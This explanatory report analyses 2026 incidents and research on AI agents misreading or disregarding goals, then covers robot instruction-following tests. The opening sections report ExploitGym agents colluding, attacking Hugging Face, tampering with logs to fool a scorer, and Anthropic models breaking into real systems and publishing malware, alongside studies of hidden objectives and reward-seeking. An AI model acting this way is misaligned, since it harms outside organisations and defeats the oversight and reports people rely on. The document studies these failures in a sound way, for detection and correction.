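ExploitGym is a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw to obtain a secret string, known as the flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

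These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was one of the three investigators. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some experts thought the agents had done what they were told. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said that the system followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley blames the people who built the test, because they measured success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated the model. He compares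 this to leaving the garden gate open and telling a dog to fetch a ball, when the dog will go to the park if the easiest ball to find is there.

On this view, the goal was misspecified, but METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Yoshua Bengio, another expert Nolan quotes, describes a general trend that fits this case better, in which more capable models often explicitly break the rules users give them.

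Many of the agents had concluded that their task was impossible with the specified flaw, and they wanted to make it look as if they had met the requirement rather than find an unusual way to meet it. A strict reading of the rule about which flaw to use therefore doesn't defend them, even though the rule might apply only to the final solution and leave an agent free to prepare for it however it liked.

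The best evidence that the agents understood the rule is METR's account of how they tried to hide that they were breaking it. An agent that had misread the rule would have had no reason to do so. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct flags. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had got its flag. They kept going because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any flag obtained by breaking the rule. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how to fool this imagined scorer.

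METR also reports that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the records, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in them. They worry that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent or exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

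The evidence therefore points mainly to a disregarded goal. The agents' behavior fits the goal "get this run recorded as a pass", a version of the reading "do whatever will count as success". If the goal was to pass the test, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the agents never abandoned it, but their instructions were narrower than that.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its technical report, calling the behavior misaligned and describing it as reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. So the same behavior can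 reflect both a disregarded goal at runtime and a misspecified reward in training. Where training rewarded cheating, the behavior isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the feedback was wrong.

The test's design also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An instruction that nobody can carry out is a bad instruction, but a competent person would report the problem. Once agents had found the message board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. An agent that joined the attack because it took these messages as instructions may have been mistaken about whose instructions counted. The chain from intention to action leaves out this error because it includes only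 one person giving the goal.

Timing explains some of the disagreement. In remarks published on July 22, the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the incident showed no sign of an attempt to mislead users. In a report published on August 26, METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% altered some of those records in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, so his remark about users may still hold.

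### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes break-ins by three of the company's models. In each test, a model had to find a flag in a fictional organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

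- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into another organization's system, and stopped when it realized that this was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information and had, "arguably reasonably", believed that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

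On September 9, Anthropic changed its verdict in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), calling the behavior misaligned. It said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

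Much of the new evidence comes from a version of the explicit-wording test in which Anthropic cut off the incident records at chosen points, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model again from there.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the system was real | No significant change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
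| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the real company in 69% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it reading only |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | Permission to end the task if its environment failed | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

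Opus 4.7 comes closest to the July account. It identified the company as real but concluded that the organizers had included it in the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the names matched. It mistook an accident for a deliberate hint, the error Milli and Dragan warn about. Clear statements about permission mostly stopped this, which suggests that a better prompt would have helped.

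Yet Opus 4.7 could have worked out that it lacked permission. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always answered that it didn't have permission. In reruns of key moments, it questioned its authorization unprompted only 1.5% of the time. A competent reader would have wondered about permission before attacking a real company, so the goal was partly misspecified and partly misread.

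Mythos 5 is harder to classify because its stated mistake was about its environment rather than its task. Anthropic reported in July that, early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated. If this was an honest mistake, it was none of the three failures, because the model understood its goal correctly and acted on a false belief about its situation. But if the model held that belief because doing so let it continue the task, the result is much closer to a disregarded goal.

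Anthropic tested this by showing each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model clearly recognized evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap could be reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the rest of the record, including the prompt that said there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and one piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the system is real as it would be if the system were simulated. The model should then put the chance that the system is real at only about 9%.

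But two independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise the chance to about 50%, and three to 91%. Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. When Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time soon after it had settled on its plan. That rate later fell to almost zero, even as signs that the internet was real kept accumulating. Sensible reliance on the prompt doesn't explain this decline.

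The model's beliefs also had surprisingly little effect on what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and added signs of reality raised that to 88%. It still went beyond its test environment in about 45% of runs. The plain statement about the public internet did stop it, so it wasn't always indifferent to reality.

A reminder of the task's scope also had mixed results. When Anthropic inserted a message restricting the model to systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three turns of the model's own activity separated the reminder from the decision, it stopped in only 40%. The reminder was still in its context, so the meaning can't have changed. This looks more like a rule losing influence than a misunderstanding returning. It also weakens the July suggestion that a clearer prompt would probably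 have prevented the problem, since the prompt would have been thousands of words and many actions back by the time it mattered.

Asking Mythos 5 directly gave less reliable evidence. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. When the researchers followed up an admission by asking why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in 7%. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of what it believed. Researchers also found hints of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

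The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, but it readily abandoned the task when explicitly permitted to. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. For these two models, the lack of a legitimate way to fail seems to have mattered more than any misunderstanding of the goal.

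Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. The edited records already contained the model's earlier bad behavior, which could have encouraged more of it, and other language models did much of the grading. Grading errors should affect comparisons between edited and unedited records less than they affect the individual percentages. The July explanation is also still true, but incomplete. None of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but a faulty test environment and a misaligned model can both contribute to the same incident.

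### The evidence that would separate the diagnoses

An investigator deciding between the three diagnoses would want the full instructions, the system's reasoning at the time, reruns with clearer wording, and records of what training rewarded. Some evidence of each kind is public for the 2026 incidents.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether a competent reader would have known the limits | METR's description of the main rule | Anthropic's description of what the prompts included and left out |
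| Reasoning at the time | What the system took its goal to be | Up to thirty verbatim excerpts, with others paraphrased | The record of Mythos 5's run and excerpts from the others |
| Reruns with changed wording | Whether clarity changes behavior | One comparison by OpenAI | Anthropic's results for three models |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behavior | Examples and a trend from OpenAI | Anthropic's estimates of how often similar reasoning occurred |

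Reruns are the weakest part of the evidence about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found that attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT, but this doesn't show whether the instructions or the software made the difference. After the incident, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of restricting access to the research model, so METR couldn't question it or test how it would have responded to clearer rules.

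The reruns are much more informative for Anthropic's models, but Anthropic both trained the models and designed and graded the reruns. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, including access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Evidence of what the testers intended, such as a written list of permitted systems, is also more useful if it dates from before the incident, because hindsight can't have influenced it. The competent-reader test would be fairly easy to run as well. Anthropic guessed in July that a human participant would have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to that this was no longer just an exercise. Researchers could check this by giving experienced security testers the same prompt and the same sequence of evidence, and recording when they stop.

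## Whether a misread goal is easier to detect than a hidden objective

Anthropic and OpenAI started from a break-in and worked backwards to what their models had taken the goal to be. A tester who wants to find such errors before they do damage has no incident to start from. The tester doesn't know what to look for if the agent has a hidden objective, but if the agent receives its goal as an input, the tester can change the goal and check whether the behavior changes to match.

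### Recovering preferences from choices

Brown and Young's maze agents received a picture of the maze as input, but no goal. In each stage of training, reaching one particular object, such as a red cross, earned 1 point, and every other step lost the agent 0.1 points. To test an agent's preferences, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a color or shape that had never been a training goal. Testing each agent on all 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair, took 27,600 episodes.

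An agent's choices are consistent if each object has a score and

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Nothing in training required this consistency. But when Brown and Young fitted 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. The scores therefore capture most of an agent's preferences.

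They also predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method describes an agent by ten numbers w, one for each color and shape, and gives an object with features φ the value

V(φ) = φ · Sw

The matrix S records how strongly training on each feature affects the agent, including how much the effect spills over to other features. To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts w to raise the value of that stage's goal, then starts the next stage from the adjusted w. The method used the same 57 fitted numbers, most of them in S, for all 298 agents in this part of the study. Even when Brown and Young fitted these numbers only to agents trained in one stage, the method predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

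If this worked for larger systems, developers would know which hidden objectives to look for before testing. So far it has worked for one type of network and one training algorithm in one kind of maze. Brown and Young also knew in advance that their agents' preferences would concern color and shape, but the CoinRun agent preferred a place, which no test with colored shapes would have revealed.

Recovered preferences also don't show which choices are mistakes. Each object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so for an agent trained only on red crosses, the 253 pairs without a red cross have no right answer.

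### Searching for something a model conceals

Testers can't list every objective a language model might have. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which extends the exercise to 56 models.

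A team can't repeat such an exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of their models had one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some of these are habits rather than objectives, but finding them takes a similar search. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

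| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator's success also depended a lot on how a model had acquired its behavior. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

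One hidden behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this in ordinary chat, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When it made the models write the user's part, they invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

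Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. One of their models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. When the goal is stated, the tester starts with the hypothesis that the agent will follow the instruction, and only has to find a case where it doesn't.

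These success rates probably overstate how easily testers would find a hidden objective that arose by accident. The investigator knew that each model was hiding something and was not penalized for wrong guesses. Narrow training of this kind may also leave traces that are unusually easy to find. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

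### An objective that agrees with the tests

An agent that reads its goal as "do whatever will count as success" passes any test that rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this reading by changing what models believed about the grader, the program that scores their work.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and someone else prefers the opposite. In one set, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks while users want double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then had both copies write code. Their measure for a style f is

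Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often a copy uses f when its documents say that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the alternative. The logit function is logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ_f is positive, the model follows the grader's preference over D's.

The documents describe two parties with conflicting preferences because documents about only one party gave misleading results. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style after reasoning that the leadership must support the law, so its behavior didn't show whom it was trying to please.

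Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. For each stage, they had to train 36 separate copies. Over the run, the models increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the relative priority they gave those three changed much less.

They also tested the model from the first and last of these stages on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leadership that wanted honesty, the last-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time and the first-stage model 40%. With the preferences reversed, the rates were 9% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the first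 stage to 4.2 at the last.

The method can miss reward-seeking, and it gave a wrong answer for one model whose training target was known. That model had learned to please users, but in three of four coding tests it appeared to slightly favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak training. They also needed many attempts to make the documents work, and say that if the method found nothing in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed.

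Models trained in this way do receive instructions, so a reward-seeking model can also misread or disregard a stated goal. In one hand-picked case, a user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately ignored the user. Anyone who read the request could see the error. But if the grader rewards following the instruction, a reward-seeking model will follow it, along with any new instruction that a tester substitutes.

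### Changing only the instruction

The instruction swap test is the simplest check on a stated goal. For a robot, it goes like this:

1. Choose a scene where at least two tasks are possible, and check that the robot is able to do both.
2. Run the robot with the usual instruction, then put everything back and run it with an instruction for the other task.
3. Record which object the robot goes for, and separately whether it finishes.

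The third step distinguishes a robot that chose the wrong object from one that fumbled the right one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) records whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the robot never completes the task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* records where the gripper first closes.

A swap doesn't require the tester to guess what else the robot might be pursuing. A robot that follows "grasp the usual object", "grasp the nearest object" or "grasp the reddest object" will fail a swap test, because none of these rules depends on the instruction. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they thought of moving it. Swaps also reveal a severe fault quickly. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13% of Jiang and colleagues' simulated swaps, and at that rate the chance that three independent swaps would all miss the fault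 is about 0.2%.

A check that takes even less work is to replace the object names in an instruction with random nouns. If the robot needs the names to choose its target, it should usually fail the original task. When Jiang and colleagues did this, π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the LIBERO-Object tasks, but its success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98.0% to 81.5%.

A robot can also respond to a new instruction by going to where the named object stood in training, as three of the six policies in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* mostly did. Testers therefore need to move the objects as well as change the instruction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports doing both with a robot that puts a named fruit on a plate. After testers swapped the positions of the target and another object, the robot grasped the target in 3 of 18 episodes.

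Testing a robot by moving objects can introduce new errors. In two of the five tasks in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the moved object ended up where a different task's object had stood in training, so a robot could reach it by going to a memorized place. Leaving out those cases cut π0.5's successes from 42 to 29 out of 200. A tester also has to guess what the robot has learned instead in order to decide what to move, which is the same problem Langosco and colleagues had.

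### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials this is 0.99%. To bring it below one in a thousand, a rate Herd considered far too high for safety, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

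Trials in robot tests are often not independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 repetitions in each of ten scenes, and the agent either always or never misreads its instructions in a given scene. The tester then has only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to about 26%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. If 5% of real requests are of a kind the tester never tried, and the agent gets all of those wrong, its actual failure rate could be almost 6% even though it passed every trial. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, π0.5 obeyed swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal but did the newly named task in only 28% of swaps on LIBERO-Object. More trials on LIBERO-Goal would not have revealed this.

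Testing an agent can itself change the distribution. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. An agent that recognizes swapped instructions as a test could be more careful with them than with ordinary requests.

The same arithmetic applies to agents without stated goals. The CoinRun agent would have passed nearly every ordinary level, however many were tested, even though its developers knew what it was supposed to do. A goal input helps because it makes informative trials easy to create. A tester can turn any scene with two possible tasks into a distinguishing trial by editing a few words.

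### Errors that testers can miss

Testers who don't use this advantage can easily miss the fault. All four of Jiang and colleagues' policies would have scored nearly perfectly on a standard benchmark. Rewording the benchmark's instructions wouldn't have helped much, because a policy that ignores instructions can pass however they are worded.

Looking inside the network can be falsely reassuring too. A linear probe could read the right object's name from policies that went for the wrong one. Attention maps, which show what parts of an image a network draws on as it processes a word, can mislead in the same way. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image, but the arm still usually went to where the object had been.

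The number of possible instructions also makes misread goals harder to detect. With 30 objects, ten destinations and five actions, there are 1,500 instructions, or 30,000 if people phrase each one in 20 ways. A random sample can estimate the overall failure rate, but a rate of 1% could mean that every instruction fails occasionally or that a few fail every time. Suppose a robot always fails when someone says "hot plate", and one request in 500 uses those words. A random sample of 300 requests has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. The robot could then pass every test but fail whenever a household that calls its stove a hot plate uses those words in a request.

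A hidden objective can be easier to map than a misread goal if it stays the same across instructions. Brown and Young could use ten numbers to describe what an agent valued because its preferences didn't depend on an instruction. An agent that is given its goal at runtime can interpret "stove" correctly and "hot plate" incorrectly, and finding one such error may reveal little about the next.

For long tasks, the tester may not know what correct behavior looks like. Few people can tell whether a 50-page market analysis considers the right competitors, whereas anyone can see whether a robot has picked up the milk. The tester could ask for two different analyses and confirm that they differ, without learning whether either one meets the request. Greenblatt's async conversion had a clear instruction and passed its tests, and the failure emerged only when he asked about it directly. It is also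 harder to run many trials when an expert needs days to judge each one, and nobody can run 300 trials of an instruction such as "make money over ten years."

### Translating internal activity into text

Testers who can't judge an agent's result may be able to judge its reasoning. If someone asks for the mug and the agent writes "the user wants the cup", testers can see the mistake. But Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of their thinking goes unwritten. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

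This is one reason the team now puts more effort into tools that inspect internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

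Such a tool could help to find both kinds of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI investigators examining a deliberately misaligned model, and these investigators did better than those with other tools. When the goal is stated, the tester could also compare each description with the instruction, a narrower search than looking for anything suspicious.

However, training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. The tool also gives some false alarms. Anthropic used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't say so. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the tool found these signs at rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and at a rate of 4% in ordinary use, where there was no test to notice. If a monitor for misread goals had the same 4% false alarm rate and caught every real misreading, but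 only one run in a thousand contained one, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Even an accurate translation might not reveal two kinds of misread goal. If the network represents the milk but then grasps the ketchup, as with the linear probes, the description "pick up the milk" won't reveal the error. And because the translator starts as a copy of the model, it might use the word "mug" for whatever the model treats as a mug, even if the model is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this second possibility.

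Lindsey says that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar point about monitoring in general, saying that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### When a stated goal makes detection easier

A misread goal is easier to detect than a hidden objective when several tasks are possible in the same situation, the agent can do each of them, and an observer can quickly tell which one it did. Fetching objects, booking flights and editing named files mostly meet these conditions. Testers can then expose an agent that ignores its instructions by changing the instruction a few times while keeping the situation the same, even if they don't know what the agent is doing instead. They also need to draw the situations and wordings from the agent's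 real work, including the particular kitchen or office where it will operate.

A misread goal is harder to detect when the error affects only a few words or depends on details that the tester hasn't thought to vary. It is barely easier to detect than a hidden objective if the agent follows instructions because doing so scores well, or if nobody can judge the result. In these cases the tester needs much the same methods as for a hidden objective, such as changing the agent's beliefs or examining its internals.

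None of these studies compares the two cases directly, and their success rates aren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues already suspected what was wrong with their robots, whereas the teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment had to discover their model's hidden objective. Brown and Young's mazes would suit a fairer comparison. Researchers could train some agents with the target object as an input and others without it, give both groups the same unwanted preference for crosses, and count how many episodes testers who don't know about the preference need to find it in each group.

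## Whether a misread goal is easier to correct

If a tester discovers that a robot fails on the words "hot plate", the quickest correction is to tell everyone in the house to say "stove". A hidden objective can't be corrected this way, because it has no wording to change. But rewording the instruction doesn't improve the robot, which will still fail when a visitor says "hot plate". More lasting corrections either reject some goals before the agent acts on them or change how the policy uses its instructions.

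### Changing the request or the scene

Rewording works when the policy already connects some other wording to the right behavior, and rewriting rules can then make the substitution automatically. It is less promising when the policy fails on plain words. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept LIBERO's scenes the same and asked π0.5 to do 59 new tasks in them. Thirteen of these changed only an object's destination, for example from the plate to the stove. π0.5 failed all 260 attempts at these and never switched to the new destination. Hou and Zhao didn't search for better wordings, but a word as plain as "stove" would be hard to improve on.

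The operator can also change the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that are possible in LIBERO's scenes but differ from the ones robots were trained on there. In 15 of them, the robot has to handle an object that was only part of the background in training. π0.5 completed these 24.4% of the time. Removing the object it usually handled in each scene raised this to 54.4%. If a robot trained to pick up the soup does so when asked for the milk, its owner could put the soup in a cupboard first, but few people would accept having to do this.

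If something prompts an agent to doubt its reading of a goal, it can also ask the operator what they meant, as in "do what I mean and check".

### Rejecting goals that the agent can't reach

Some mistaken goals are impossible, and a separate checker can reject these before the agent pursues them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker for agents that plan by imagining situations to aim for, called targets. A learned model proposes the targets, and it sometimes proposes impossible ones.

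One of their test games is a grid with lava, a monster, a sword and a shield. The agent needs both items to defeat the monster and can't drop either one. A proposed target can be:

- reachable, such as holding the sword when the agent has nothing yet
- never reachable, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it
- possible in the game but not from here, such as holding only the shield when the agent already has the sword

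The checker, which they call a target evaluator, is a network that learns how many steps the agent would need to get from state s to target g. After each step from s to s′, it updates its estimate D:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the game ends there without satisfying it. If the agent can never reach the target, every update adds a step and the estimate keeps growing. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps, so adding up the first τ probabilities gives the chance of reaching the target within τ steps.

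Ordinary hindsight relabeling would teach the evaluator only about targets the agent reached, so Zhao and colleagues also trained it on targets from the model that proposes them and on states from other episodes. For example, an episode where the agent took the shield first provides the target "shield but no sword", which is impossible in one where it took the sword first.

With one planning agent, about 3% of proposed targets were never reachable and about 5% were unreachable from the current state. Because of the evaluator, the agent chose such targets less often and did better on new levels. The evaluator also helped two other kinds of agent, one of which learns from imagined steps. All these experiments used small grid games, where the researchers could calculate which targets were reachable.

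The evaluator checks whether a target can be reached, not whether anyone wants it. The end of a CoinRun level is reachable, and so is the ketchup when someone has asked for milk. The evaluator also needs a test for whether a state satisfies the target. If that test accepts ketchup as milk, the evaluator will report that milk is reachable whenever the ketchup is.

Instructions can also be impossible to carry out. *VLN-NF* (2026) tells navigation agents to find something that isn't in the room they're sent to. The right response is to search and then report that it wasn't found. Most vision-language-action models can't respond this way because, as *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out, they are trained only on successful demonstrations.

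### Amplifying the instruction

A policy that mostly follows the scene may still respond slightly to its instruction, and developers can amplify this response without retraining the policy. The method in *When Vision Overrides Language* computes two planned movements, a₁ with the instruction and a₀ without it, and the robot carries out

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger ω exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5. They obtained a₀ either by leaving out the instruction or by training a second model that never receives one. These are the results on LIBERO-CF, where the usual object is the one from the scene's original task:

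| Version of π0.5 | Touched named object | Finished named task | Touched usual object | Finished usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Amplified, instruction left out for a₀ | 40.5% | 16.8% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| Amplified, second model for a₀ | 46.3% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 36.2% |

Even the best version did the usual task more often than the one it was asked to do. OpenVLA-OFT, which ignored instructions more than π0.5 did, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. This may be because the formula amplifies a₁ − a₀, which is zero when the instruction makes no difference to the planned movement. Raising ω too far also makes the robot clumsier.

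Amplification can't supply a missing skill either. A real robot tried four unfamiliar tasks ten times each under each condition. With no demonstrations of these tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts without amplification and 8 of 40 with it, and all 11 successes were on the same task. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 22 attempts without amplification and 30 with it.

The method also depends on the instruction pushing the robot in the right direction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested it after moving the named objects. When the instruction named the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached the can in 21 of 50 attempts without amplification and in only 5 with it. It mostly went for the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. The word "soup" was sending the arm to the soup's old position, so amplifying the instruction made the misreading worse. Amplification also lowered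 success on LIBERO's ordinary tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

The researchers' own correction amplifies the route π0.5 uses to find the named object in the image and subtracts the direct route, which relies on where the object stood in training. This raised π0.5's success at reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only to 95.2%. For the milk, successful reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50 attempts. Nothing helped with the BBQ sauce, because the network had only a weak connection between the name and the bottle.

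On three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, the same correction raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object from 17.7% to 30.9%, but π0.5 still failed to do this in about seven of ten attempts. The correction also depended on knowing how this policy went wrong. A developer who knew only that the robot sometimes fetched the wrong thing could easily have chosen the method that worsened performance on the soup task.

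### Training on other instructions in the same scene

Developers can also retrain the policy, and the obvious way is to demonstrate several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao did this with about 150 new demonstrations per task in their larger runs:

| π0.5 trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new tasks and 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
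| 5 new tasks and 40 originals | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new tasks and 40 originals | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao attribute the 90% to memorization rather than a cure. With one new task in one scene, the training data again fit the rule "do this scene's usual task", with the new task as the usual one. They didn't test this version on anything else, so it may no longer do the original task when asked.

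The extra training did little to fix the general fault. On all 59 new tasks, the two versions that also trained on the 40 original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before the extra training. Their success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%.

These were small training runs, though. The runs in the second and third rows of the table had the same number of training steps, but the third had nearly seven times as many demonstrations, so the policy probably saw each one far less often. That could explain part of the drop from 28% to 4%. The results show that a modest amount of extra data can fail, but a large and varied dataset may still work, as the π0.7 paper reports.

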